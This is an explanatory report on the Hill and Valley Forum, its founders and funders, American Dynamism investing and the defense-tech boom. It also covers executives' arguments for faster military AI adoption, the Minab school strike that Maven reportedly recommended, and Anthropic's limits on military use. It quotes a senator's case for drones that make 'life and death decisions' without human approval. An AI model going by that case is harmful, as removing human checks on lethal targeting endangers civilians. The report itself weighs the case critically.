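# The Hill and Valley Forum, defense AI and American Dynamism

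## What is the Hill and Valley Forum, and who runs it?

The Hill and Valley Forum is an annual conference in Washington where technology founders and investors meet members of Congress and federal officials. The name refers to Capitol Hill and Silicon Valley. Jacob Helberg, a former policy adviser at Google, founded it with two venture capitalists, Christian Garrett and Delian Asparouhov. It grew out of private dinners and became publicly known under its present name in March 2023. Since 2024 it has included a full day of public panels. The main subjects are artificial intelligence, rivalry with China and the sale of new technology to the US military. Its message overlaps with American Dynamism, the case for investing in companies that serve the US national interest.

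Prime contractors are the large, established firms, such as Lockheed Martin, that hold the Pentagon's main weapons contracts. A defense start-up, such as the drone maker Anduril, is a younger company that develops military products largely with private money and then sells them. This money is venture capital, which investors give young companies in return for shares, hoping that a few will grow enormously. They gain when the Pentagon buys from a company whose shares they hold, and often earlier, when other investors begin to expect that it will.

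### From a dinner to a conference

The original plan was a dinner for 40 people, at four tables of ten, according to Axios' *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"*. About 100 came, according to Helberg in an interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Jacob Helberg on Hill and Valley's 10x growth* (2025). The fullest history, a Washington Post report from May 2024 that the Daily Herald republished as *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, places the first dinner on Washington's Embassy Row in 2022. It was meant to introduce lawmakers to the few Silicon Valley companies that then wanted to sell defense technology to the government. More dinners followed, and the circle came to include the Republican congressman Mike Gallagher and senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Bob Menendez, a Democrat.

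TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, was the group's first cause. In March 2023 the group was planning a private dinner for the evening before TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, testified in Congress. It expected about 200 guests, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley and Capitol Hill Build an Anti-China Alliance*. Helberg was already meeting lawmakers every couple of weeks to urge a ban, and he later said he had spoken to more than 100 members of Congress about the app. In April 2024 President Biden signed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or face a ban.

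The Post credited the group with helping to draft and promote that law, though it also described Helberg's warnings about the app as largely undocumented. The dinners' contribution is harder to establish. Pirate Wires (2025), a technology publication, wrote that, according to forum "lore," the ban began over dinners around the event. That word seems right, because although several news organizations have described Helberg's lobbying in detail, the dinners were private and left little evidence of what the guests agreed.

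The forum held its first public event on May 1, 2024, a week after Biden signed the TikTok law. The event had panels during the day and a reception in the evening. The Washington Times (2024) previewed it as a gathering of more than 200 people focused on AI security. The program included officials from the CIA and the Department of Homeland Security, and executives from Anduril and from Palantir, the data-analysis company that sells to the military and intelligence agencies. Helberg told the paper that Washington spent too much of its AI debate on containing risks, and that the country should develop military AI as fast as it could.

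The theme of the forum on April 30, 2025, was reindustrialization, the return of manufacturing to the United States (The Washington Times, 2025). *Welcome to the China Hawk Industrial Complex* (Black, 2025) describes a 450-seat theater in the Capitol Visitor Center and more than 40 panelists, including ten members of Congress. Many more people wanted to attend than the theater could seat. Helberg said that protesters had come with fake press badges, which he took as a sign that the event had become prominent.

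The 2026 conference took place on March 24 in a larger venue, the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium, a few blocks from the White House. Its organizers expected roughly 1,000 people, according to TBPN Digest's *Hill & Valley Forum preview* (2026). They built the program around the country's 250th anniversary and the question of how to turn its record of invention into lasting industrial leadership. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave the keynote. Munis (2026), in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*, reported that anxiety about China came up in nearly every session, but that lawmakers and companies disagreed over whether American firms should sell their most advanced technology abroad. The public mood was less friendly than in earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Shows Off Dimon and Ties to Trump* (2026) noted growing concern about AI's effect on the economy and its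 use in the Iran war.

Attendance at the forum grew tenfold over four years, from about 100 guests in 2022 to about 1,000 in 2026. That is slower than the tenfold annual growth mentioned in Helberg's interview.

Sources also give different counts of the forums because they start from different points. The Hill & Valley Forum Podcast calls the 2025 meeting the fourth annual one, which makes the 2022 dinner the first. Counting from March 2023 makes the 2025 meeting the third. The "third year" in the forum's 2026 press release refers only to the daytime program, which began in 2024. The forum's page of past events is unreliable on dates. It lists three sessions under both 2024 and 2025, including one on "AI factories" with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia. Press coverage from the time places Huang's talk in 2025. The page's 2024 list also omits the panel that reporters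 wrote about most that year, on America's readiness for "an AI Pearl Harbor".

### The July 2025 summit with President Trump

Between its 2025 and 2026 conferences, the forum co-hosted a separate event, Winning the AI Race, on July 23, 2025. Whom You Know's *President Donald J. Trump to Deliver Keynote Address* (2025) announced it as a half-day summit. The other host was All-In, a podcast by four technology investors, including David Sacks, who was also the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Goldman's *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) reported that all three of the forum's founders appeared on stage with the podcast's hosts before an audience of several hundred.

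The event marked the release of the administration's AI Action Plan, which Sacks had helped write. The plan made more than 90 recommendations, including lighter regulation, more data centers and easier exports of American technology to approved countries. It also promoted domestic production of autonomous drones for the Pentagon. Trump gave the keynote and signed executive orders to speed up building data centers and exporting AI systems.

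The forum was a late addition as co-host. According to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), Sacks first planned for All-In to host alone, and the podcast asked potential sponsors for $1 million each in return for access to a private reception and other events. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, worried that this would look like an official endorsement of the podcast and called for a co-host. Two unnamed people described Wiles's part to the Times, and Sacks's spokeswoman, Jessica Hoffman, confirmed that he went to the forum's organizers. She also said that the reception never took place and that All-In lost money on the event. In a letter reported by TheWrap, Sacks's lawyers rejected any implication that the podcast had sought to profit from it.

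Whichever account of the money is right, the episode shows that by mid-2025 the forum was an acceptable host when the White House needed one more respectable than an official's own podcast. It could also move quickly. TBPN Digest's *Zak Kukoff breaks down Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025) put the preparation time at roughly ten days and the forum's staff at around 30.

### The founders and their interests

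Each founder had a financial interest in, or a job with, companies whose executives spoke at the forum.

Garrett is a partner at 137 Ventures, whose holdings include Anduril, the rocket company SpaceX and Hadrian, which runs factories for other manufacturers. Asparouhov is president and co-founder of the start-up Varda Space Industries. He is also a partner at Founders Fund, the billionaire Peter Thiel's venture firm, which helped create Anduril and has funded it from early on. Thiel also co-founded Palantir. Asparouhov told Axios that more and more companies had wanted to serve the national security community, and that the forum had "helped embolden that trend".

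At the time of the March 2023 dinner, Helberg was the newest member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises Congress on threats from China. In August 2023 he also became senior adviser to Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and he held both posts during the final push for the TikTok law. Trump then nominated him as under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment, and he had taken office by the 2026 forum.

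Helberg said in a May 2025 ethics disclosure that he would keep investments in hundreds of companies, including Anduril, SpaceX and OpenAI, according to *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy* (Shaw, 2025). Many of these companies have ties to Khosla Ventures, where his husband, Keith Rabois, is a managing director, or to Founders Fund, where Rabois was previously a partner. Shaw wrote that Helberg acknowledged a heightened risk of conflicts of interest, and that senators barely raised the matter at his confirmation hearing.

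The charge against Helberg predates that nomination. In The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024), Bill Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of US military policy, said it was a clear conflict of interest for a Palantir adviser to sit on the commission, because its members could recommend more public money for the technology Palantir sells. Experts told the publication they saw no legal conflict that would bar Helberg from serving. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted Helberg to make clear in which role he was speaking. Helberg had not done so consistently. His commission biography opened with his Palantir job, but the company was not mentioned at a hearing in February 2024.

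Helberg has denied having a stake. In a newspaper advertisement in April 2024, he and the investor Vinod Khosla wrote that they did not "stand to gain or lose anything" from the TikTok bill and spoke as private citizens. *Open Letter from Jacob Helberg and Vinod Khosla to U.S. Senators* (Helberg and Khosla, 2024), released the same month, did list both of Helberg's positions. His denial is plausible for the bill alone, since Palantir does not compete with a video app. But it doesn't answer Hartung's point, because Palantir can gain from a worsening rivalry with China whatever happens to TikTok. When the Post asked him about the broader accusation of self-interest, Helberg called such criticism "unhealthy" and compared the firms to the arms makers of the Second World War, who profited while the whole country benefited more. In defending the firms' interest this way, he more or less conceded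 that it exists.

### Who pays for it

Helberg and his co-founders' firms, 137 Ventures and Founders Fund, paid for the March 2023 dinner. Founders Fund was also a sponsor of the 2024 dinner. 137 Ventures was probably still contributing in 2025, since a photograph of the three founders on stage that year is credited to "Getty Images for 137 Ventures". Visa and the New York Stock Exchange sponsored the July 2025 summit, but the organizers declined to tell The New York Times how much either company had paid.

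The forum has since gained a more formal body, the Hill & Valley Forum Foundation. The forum's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* names the foundation as host of the 2026 event and lists international delegations and small private discussions among its other work. The forum's mission statement says there was a need for a "neutral, credible forum", but the site names no donors or board members and publishes no accounts, so little is public about who paid for a conference of 1,000 people. The known funders from the early years were investors in the companies on stage, which makes the claim of neutrality hard to accept without more disclosure.

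### How bipartisan is it?

The Hill & Valley Forum (2026) describes itself in its 2026 press release as a "bipartisan, bicoastal alliance of technology accelerationists". Prominent Democrats have taken part. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and Senator Cory Booker were on the program in 2024, and Senators Jeanne Shaheen and Jack Reed were on it in 2025. Congressman Ritchie Torres appears on the forum's list of past speakers and attendees, and several guests in 2025 singled him out as the politician who best understood the industry. The 2025 dinner seated 17 Republicans and 17 Democrats and was off the record, according to TBPN Digest (2025).

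The forum's leaders have leaned toward Trump. The 2024 event closed with a video message from him while he was campaigning to return to the White House, so lists that count him among that year's speakers can mislead. The Post also reported that Helberg and associates were preparing an executive order for a future Trump presidency that would dismantle Biden's rules on AI. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the group, and Helberg declined to comment. Trump revoked Biden's order on AI safety after taking office in January 2025, but this does not establish that anyone used the group's draft.

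Helberg once donated to Democrats, but by 2025 he was a major Trump donor and a nominee for office. He opened that year's forum by saying that the counterculture of 2021 had become the mainstream. Newcomer's *In Washington, Silicon Valley's Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus* described the day as having the trappings of an early victory lap. At the 2026 forum, Munis quoted three Republican lawmakers (Johnson, Scott and Senator Jim Banks) and none from other parties, though one reporter's choice of quotes is weak evidence about the full day's program.

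The forum's guest list can fairly be called bipartisan, as can the alarm about China that brought many of the guests. Its position on AI is much less bipartisan. It is accelerationist, meaning that it favors developing technology faster and with fewer restraints, and the Biden and Trump administrations took opposite sides on that question.

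## What is American Dynamism, and how closely is the forum tied to it?

Katherine Boyle, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, introduced the term American Dynamism in a January 2022 essay. The firm, one of the largest in venture capital, built an investment practice on her case for start-ups that serve the national interest. The forum's dinners began the same year, but the people behind them came from other firms. The forum's closest ties are to Founders Fund, which based its defense investing on a different argument.

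### Boyle's argument

Boyle (2022) began *Building American Dynamism* with a familiar complaint about American decline. Public institutions were failing and losing trust, and the withdrawal from Afghanistan had damaged even the military's standing. But she thought the pessimists were wrong to include technology in the decline. The six most valuable US companies were all technology companies, whereas none of the top six had been in 1996. During the pandemic, she wrote, Moderna's vaccine and services such as Zoom had made up for government's shortcomings. The vaccine is an awkward example because Moderna developed it with government scientists and a great deal of federal money.

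Boyle concluded that start-ups should take on national problems, from defense and public safety to housing and education, and called this the "only way" to reverse stagnation. In her view, special interests and bad incentives had made government the last holdout from the software revolution. She did not propose to reform it first; start-ups would sell to the government, compete with it, or do both.

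She gave three reasons for acting now. First, companies that build rockets or weapons need a lot of money, and investors were looking for opportunities in these sectors. She argued that venture capitalists handle risk better than federal agencies because their pay depends on results. Second, young people who might once have entered public service were joining start-ups instead. Third, the government was changing as a customer, "albeit reluctantly". Officials used modern software at home and 20-year-old software at work, and the Pentagon had begun to doubt that it could compete with adversaries without links to Silicon Valley.

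### Venture capital and the War on Terror

Boyle argued that private investors allocate money better than the government does. Over two decades, she said, roughly $1 trillion had gone to venture-backed companies in the United States and $6 trillion to the War on Terror and nation-building in Afghanistan. She attributed the difference in outcomes to "incentives, not investment".

The two sums did not buy comparable things. Venture capitalists bought shares in companies, hoping to sell them at a profit. The government paid for troops, operations and reconstruction to pursue political aims that no company could have taken on for profit. The comparison also sets venture capital's best-known successes against one of the government's worst failures. The typical venture fund did much worse. Founders Fund's *What happened to the future?*, a manifesto from around 2011, says the industry's mean and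 median returns had been negative since 1999. That period covers about half of Boyle's two decades.

It would be fairer to compare venture capital with public spending on technology, where the government's record is much better. In Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, Stephens, Anduril's co-founder and executive chairman, credits defense research funding with radar, GPS and the internet. Much of the industry that Boyle admires grew out of those projects.

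Her point about incentives holds in a narrower form. Investors can abandon a failing company quickly, while an official who keeps a failing program alive rarely loses anything personally. But venture capitalists mostly risk other people's money. Founders Fund says that a firm's partners conventionally supply only 1% of a fund, although its own partners and employees supply about 20%.

A bigger difficulty is that defense start-ups sell mainly to the institution whose failures Boyle describes. In a 2022 interview, Noahpinion's *Katherine Boyle, venture capitalist*, she said that the officers who choose what the Pentagon buys did not win promotion by working with start-ups. The Pentagon boasted of backing 2,500 technology companies with small grants, but she doubted that even 25 would grow into major defense companies. She wanted it to "pick some big winners" and give them production contracts,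 which are bulk orders for finished products. She feared that private capital and the best software engineers would go elsewhere if such orders did not come in the next 18 months.

So her plan works only if officials choose well, which is what she says they are bad at. When a start-up develops a product with private money, taxpayers don't pay for designs that never work, but they can still pay for the wrong product if an official orders it. Success could also bring the old problem back, since a few big winners with one dominant customer would look a lot like today's prime contractors. Stephens raised that danger when he asked Arena's interviewer whether Boeing's $20 billion contract for a new fighter plane was a real contract or a bailout. As a competitor, he has reason to be harsh, but the government would have the same motive to rescue Anduril if it came to depend on the company.

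### From an essay to a $1.2 billion fund

Boyle has always presented American Dynamism as a way to make money. In a speech published as *How to Win the Fight for America* (Boyle, 2023), she called it a strategy rather than a "marketing gimmick". She also distinguished it from impact investing, in which investors may accept lower returns for a social benefit. Companies that make physical products for government or heavily regulated markets are unusually hard to build at first. Once they have solved the technical problems, she argued, they can dominate their sectors for decades, as SpaceX has done.

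The firm's second American Dynamism fund totaled just under $1.2 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *American Dynamism and its defense tech descend on D.C*. David Ulevitch, who leads the practice with Boyle, said this was "essentially doubling" the fund, which implies that the first was about $600 million. He wanted to be able to invest more in breakout companies, such as Anduril and the autonomous shipbuilder Saronic. Axios said the money was meant for aerospace, energy, defense and supply chains. Without housing and education, which were prominent in Boyle's essay, the practice looks more like the forum's program.

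The fund is a small part of the more than $15 billion that Andreessen Horowitz raised early in 2026, but the firm has committed more to American Dynamism than this fund alone. Ulevitch (2025), in *Investing Capital to Defend the Nation*, wrote that the practice had already invested "billions of dollars". That is more than the first fund held, so much of it presumably came from the firm's other funds. He also argued that investors, not government, are essential to defending the country, though he wanted pension funds, insurers and endowments to join in "with support from the government" because venture capital alone was too small for the task.

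Anduril has become the best example of the strategy's success. In June 2025 it raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion, more than double its value ten months earlier. Founders Fund led that round with $1 billion, its largest investment ever, according to *The Billionaire Moment* (2025). Andreessen Horowitz and Thrive Capital, another venture firm, led the next round in May 2026, which raised $5 billion at a valuation of $61 billion. By July, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and Wang, 2026) was comparing the company's possible value with those of Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin. In October Anduril let employees sell shares at a valuation of about $90 billion, according to *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026). Its 2025 revenue was $2.2 billion, so the October valuation was about 41 times the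 previous year's sales.

### Founders Fund's thesis

Bruce Gibney, who wrote the Founders Fund manifesto, also started from stagnation but blamed venture capital for it. Investors had once backed semiconductors, personal computers and biotechnology when each looked risky. From the late 1990s, he argued, they turned to small improvements and "fake problems", and both technology and their own returns suffered. He wanted them to back talented people working on hard scientific and engineering problems. *FLIGHT OF FANCY*, a New Yorker article, judged the manifesto underwhelming as an investment thesis but noted that readers had treated it almost as a spiritual treatise.

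Boyle thought the pessimists' major error was claiming that technology had stagnated, whereas Gibney saw real progress in computing and communications but very little in transport, energy or space. Gibney also made no appeal to the national interest. His manifesto has chapters on aerospace, biotechnology, software, energy and the internet, but none on defense, and it mentions Palantir only in passing. It discusses the government mostly as a regulator or a buyer of rocket launches.

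They also differ on whether investors should want other firms to make the same kind of investment. Boyle told Noahpinion that if her firm did its job well, every venture firm would have an American Dynamism practice. Gibney listed unpopularity first among the marks of a promising company, because popular investments tend to be expensive. Anduril met that test in 2017, when much of Silicon Valley regarded weapons work as taboo, but a defense start-up raising money in 2026 does not.

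### The two firms' ties to the forum

Founders Fund has direct ties to the forum. Asparouhov is a partner there, and the firm helped pay for the early dinners. Stephens, another partner and Anduril's chairman, spoke at the forum in March 2026. His investments for Founders Fund include Asparouhov's company, Varda. The Hill & Valley Forum's *HILL AND VALLEY FORUM 2025* lists Thiel and Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, among past speakers and attendees.

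Andreessen Horowitz's documented ties to the Hill & Valley Forum are through companies, speakers and ideas. Both it and Garrett's firm, 137 Ventures, have invested in Anduril and Hadrian. The forum's list of past speakers and attendees includes Josh Kushner, the founder of Thrive Capital, but no Andreessen Horowitz partner. This is weak evidence that no partner took part, since the list also omits Senator Cory Booker, who was on the 2024 program. No public document shows that the firm sponsored the forum, but the forum doesn't publish its donors.

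Andreessen Horowitz also runs its own event, the American Dynamism Summit, which it opened to the press for the first time in 2026. The one-day meeting took place at a hotel a few blocks from the Capitol. Palantir's Alex Karp, a past forum speaker, appeared there, as did NASA head Jared Isaacman, whom the forum had also announced for its own 2026 program. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, took questions about the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. Ulevitch told Axios that much of the government's new openness to start-ups came about "because you put people in the same room together", which the forum's dinners also do.

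The forum is therefore best understood as a meeting place for investors who own stakes in some of the same companies and want the same customer to buy from those companies. It is not an arm of Andreessen Horowitz or its investment practice.

### Is there a bubble?

Venture capitalists put a record $37.9 billion into defense technology in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the previous quarter's total, according to data from PitchBook cited in *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter* (Garfinkle, 2026). The number of deals was 269, close to the first quarter's 262, but the first-quarter total was $19.8 billion, so the average deal grew from about $76 million to $141 million. Such totals depend heavily on what counts as defense. PitchBook counted about $17 billion in the first quarter of 2025 alone, while *Anduril's Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout*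 (Lazarus, 2026) gives $17.9 billion for that whole year.

Stephens thinks the valuations of defense start-ups no longer reflect their business. He told Lazarus that nearly all mid-stage ones trade at 50 to 200 times their revenue, compared with 2 to 2.5 times for the defense industry as a whole. He expects little more than "a couple of new credible players". He said many of the others will fail because their founders are too proud to sell for less than their last valuation. In *The defense tech boom has become a bubble* (Garfinkle, 2026), he described companies that could be spending millions of dollars a month without a single production contract. Schimpf agreed that there was "a bit of a bubble".

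Stephens profits from enthusiasm for defense start-ups, which makes his warning more credible. But he also competes with other funds for deals and with other companies for contracts, and a prediction of very few winners suits Anduril. Anduril's valuation is hard to justify by the standard he applies to other start-ups. At 2.5 times revenue, a valuation of $90 billion would require $36 billion in annual sales, about 16 times what Anduril sold in 2025. Its revenue more than doubled that year, and its investors are betting on many more years of fast growth.

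Other investors share the worry. Mina Faltas of Washington Harbour Partners said the market reminded him of 2021, the peak of the last venture boom. Aidan Madigan-Curtis of Eclipse complained of "tourist investors" who follow famous names without studying what a company can do. Ali Javaheri, an analyst at PitchBook, thought it was too early to call the boom a bubble because the Pentagon's new way of buying had not yet settled.

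Even if there is a bubble, the public may gain from it. In *Venture Capital and National Security*, published by the Hoover Institution in November 2026, Dan Berkenstock and Maggie Gray describe venture-backed start-ups as a reserve of companies that can design and test new weapons quickly, with private investors bearing much of the early cost and risk. If most of these companies fail, the military could still benefit from the designs, factories and trained engineers that investors paid for.

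The argument is strongest for the early stages. *The Warfighter's Pipeline*, an earlier Hoover paper by Berkenstock and Chung, says that funding innovation is not enough and that success should be measured by how many new capabilities reach the troops. Getting them there takes public money. The public may also bear more of the early risk than the Hoover argument suggests. The Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital, which lends to companies in critical technologies, has asked for more than $20 billion for 2027, and Ulevitch wants pension funds to invest as well. If both happen, taxpayers and pensioners would share the losses in a crash, and the military could lose suppliers it relies on.

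## What did Anduril, Palantir and Scale AI argue about military AI?

Executives from all three companies told the forum that the US military should adopt AI faster because its rivals, above all China, would not wait. In 2026 Anduril's Trae Stephens added that a technology company makes a moral choice when it refuses military work. By then there were two hard cases for the argument: American forces were using AI to help choose targets in a war with Iran, and the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic for insisting on limits to how the military used its models.

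### What the three companies sell

Anduril makes autonomous drones and other weapons. In March 2026 it began production at Arsenal-1, a $1 billion plant in Ohio, as Stone reported for Reuters. The plant's first product is Fury, a combat drone that flies alongside crewed fighter jets. Palantir supplies Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, which began in 2017 as Project Maven. Scale AI labels the images and other data that the military uses to train AI. It also sells Donovan, software that helps officers and intelligence analysts draw conclusions from large amounts of unsorted information.

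In 2025, Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, and Alexandr Wang, Scale's co-founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's AI work. In September, Scale lost a data-labeling contract worth up to $708 million to a smaller start-up, Enabled Intelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *Scale AI Loses to Smaller Startup in Bid for US Intel Work* (2025). But its defense business kept growing. The Pentagon signed a separate agreement with Scale that month worth up to $100 million, and raised the limit to $500 million in May 2026. Harris (2026), Scale's head of defense, wrote in *Scale AI Expands Pentagon AI Partnership to $500 Million* that demand had exceeded the original limit, but did not say how much the Pentagon had ordered.

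Scale AI has been less visible at the forum. Wang spoke there in 2024, but neither Axios' *OpenAI and Palantir execs to headline Hill & Valley Forum* (2026) nor the March announcement from The Hill & Valley Forum (2026) names anyone from the company among the 2026 speakers. Both lists were incomplete, so someone from Scale AI may still have taken part.

### The case for speed

Wang made the fullest case in 2024, on a panel that The Cognitive Revolution later released as the podcast episode *Implications of AI on the Global Balance of Power*. When the moderator, Senator Cory Booker, asked what regulation the country needed, Wang answered that his "greatest fear" was that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would not use AI enough. He thought the moment was urgent because AI was advancing unusually fast while conflicts were multiplying. He also expected Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin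 to take bolder risks as they neared the end of their rule.

Other speakers supplied the rest of the argument over the next two years. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. China is moving quickly. Wang said in 2024 that China and Russia were putting new technology to use much faster than the Pentagon could under its existing rules. In 2026 Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave China a "marginal advantage" in applying AI practically, though Munis quoted him as speaking about the economy.
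2. AI decides who has the advantage in war. Palantir's Alex Karp discussed Ukraine and Israel as early examples in 2024, in a session released as The Hill & Valley podcast's *Alex Karp, Jacob Helberg on Early Lessons from Ukraine and Israel*. He thought culture was the main obstacle to progress.
3. Delay therefore weakens deterrence, the power to discourage an attack by making it too costly. Emil Michael, then Trump's nominee for the Pentagon's top technology post, said in 2025 that in an AI race "every minute you're losing is costly", according to Confino (2025), in *Silicon Valley has been trying to shake up defense contracting for years*. Karp argued that year that the best way to minimize deaths was to be "so strong that nobody attacks you".
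4. Refusing to help is a moral choice. In 2026 Stephens said that companies may decline government work but that there is "no moral neutrality in that decision". He blamed Silicon Valley's resistance to projects such as Maven for helping adversaries grow stronger.

Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, took the argument furthest. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's magazine, he said in 2024 that Americans would have to accept AI drones that make "life and death decisions" because their enemies would surely build them. Such a drone would be an autonomous weapon, meaning it could select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

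### How strong is the case about China?

Most of the speakers' evidence about China concerned research and commercial products. Wang said that Chinese companies had built some of the best open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. Andrew Ng, who runs the investment firm AI Fund and sat on the same panel, pointed to research from Tsinghua University in Beijing. Stephens spoke more directly about the military, saying that Chinese military documents had first discussed AI weapons in the early 2010s. But those documents show what interested planners at the time, not what Chinese forces can do now. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so outsiders have not seen how its military AI performs in one.

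Wang's claim was about how quickly China's armed forces adopt technology. Good commercial models aren't enough to prove it, but that doesn't mean China is behind.

The speakers also disagreed about where China's strength in AI comes from. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the 2024 panel that it would be "chronically stupid" to underestimate Chinese researchers' inventiveness. Sankar said in 2026 that the Chinese had AI only because of "distillation attacks", meaning training their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported a similar split. One unnamed US official said that Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. If Sankar is right, better protection of American models would slow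 China down and give the Pentagon less reason to rush.

The war with Iran also complicates the claim that AI decides military advantage. The United States and Israel had used more than 11,000 munitions by the time of the March 2026 forum, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Iran is real, but defense techies still prefer war gaming China*. The founder of a weapons company told the magazine that sending the stockpile to the Middle East "undercuts deterrence in the Pacific". Software that finds targets faster is of little use once the missiles run out, and it may help use them up sooner. Anduril's investment in a large factory suggests the company understands this.

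The United States need not match China in everything, even if China is moving fast. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, said the 2024 panel had left him "a bit uneasy". He wanted the country to judge AI by its practical value and a careful study of its risks, and he feared that "us-versus-them thinking" would lead to bad decisions. He hoped for cooperation with all nations, though he admitted that people might call him a dreamer. In early 2025 Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America must win the AI war", and a conference audience in Qatar largely disagreed with him, according to Tech Edition's *Web Summit attendees push back against Scale AI CEO's call* (2025).

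Cooperation on military AI would be hard to police because inspectors cannot easily check what software a drone is running, as they can count missiles. A country can still limit its own weapons without a treaty, and may have selfish reasons to do so, since a drone that attacks the wrong people harms the side that launched it. Young's argument leaves out this possibility. An enemy's autonomous drones are a reason to learn how to defeat them, which may or may not require copying them. The best reply on his side is that jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator, so a drone that has to wait for permission may fail just when troops need it.

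### Gaza and the promise of precise weapons

A protester interrupted Karp's session at the forum in April 2025 and accused him of getting rich by killing Palestinians, including her family, with Palantir's technology. "Mostly terrorists, that's true," he answered. Security removed her after she asked whether "mostly" made it acceptable to kill innocent civilians, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Tech bros go to Washington*. Palantir had agreed the year before to supply Israel with technology for "war-related missions".

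Karp replied more fully after the protester had gone. He said the West should have the "most precise deadly weapons possible" to minimize unnecessary deaths (Combs, *Alex Karp tells pro-Palestine protester she is 'product of an evil force'*). He called her an unwitting product of Hamas. He also said that Palestinians were dying mainly because Hamas had realized there were "millions and millions of useful idiots" (Linn, 2025, *Palantir's Alex Karp shuts down pro-Palestinian heckler in resurfaced clip*).

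His claim about precision is partly right. An accurate weapon with a small warhead can spare bystanders whom a cruder weapon would kill. But if the attacker has chosen the wrong target, accuracy doesn't help the people there. Precision can also make strikes easier to justify, so commanders may order more of them.

Karp gave no figures to support "mostly". Combs put the number of Palestinians killed in Gaza by then at more than 52,567, but that total doesn't show how many died in strikes that Palantir's software supported. Blaming Hamas doesn't answer the protester either, because even if Hamas bears much of the responsibility for the war, a company that supplies one side still has to say how many civilian deaths it would accept.

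### Maven and the school in Minab

The US-Israeli war on Iran began on February 28, 2026. Maven helped the American military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The system classifies possible targets and recommends weapons for attacking them. Responsible Statecraft reported that it used Anthropic's model Claude to help rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes.

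On that first day two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. Responsible Statecraft reported in March that 180 children had died. Bloomberg later reported at least 123 children killed, and *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) says reported totals, including adults, range from 150 to 175. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The March figure is probably too high, since it exceeds the later counts of everyone killed.

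The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so most of what is public about the cause comes from Bloomberg's reporting. Officials involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that outdated satellite imagery, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but he was not reporting the result of an investigation.

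Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). That could be true in a narrow sense, because if a military database still listed the site as a legitimate target, Maven may have processed the entry as designed. But a system that turns old data into a recommendation can make the data look more reliable than it is. A thousand targets in a day is more than 40 an hour. Many teams work at once, so that rate isn't a measure of how long anyone spent on the school, but less time per target generally means fewer chances to notice a mistake.

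The public does not know what Maven showed its users about the site or what checks those users made before approving the strike. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that he did not know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had played. Until the Pentagon publishes its review, it is fair to say that AI reportedly contributed to the strike, but not that AI caused it.

The strike is still a serious problem for the arguments made at the forum. Tomahawks are precise weapons, and according to Bloomberg these hit a site that the American targeting system had recommended. The failure was in choosing the target, which is the step Maven is supposed to improve. Faster adoption makes that step riskier unless the military also keeps its data current and retains enough people to check it.

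None of the 25 sessions at the forum on March 24 was devoted to the war, even though 166 lawmakers had by then signed letters asking whether AI played a part in the strike. The organizers had begun planning long before the fighting started, which may partly explain the omission, but they announced new sessions on March 10, including one on the space economy, and could have added one on Iran. A few speakers mentioned the war. Sankar called it "the ultimate exercise" and wanted the Pentagon to use it to try many more kinds of low-cost attack drone. In an interview at the event, Shaun Maguire, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, said the lesson was to strike hard from the start.

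### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic had been part of the forum's coalition. Clark agreed with Wang in 2024 that "the greatest risk is us not using it", though he also wanted the government to test whether the technology worked. He was on the program again in 2025. Anthropic loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

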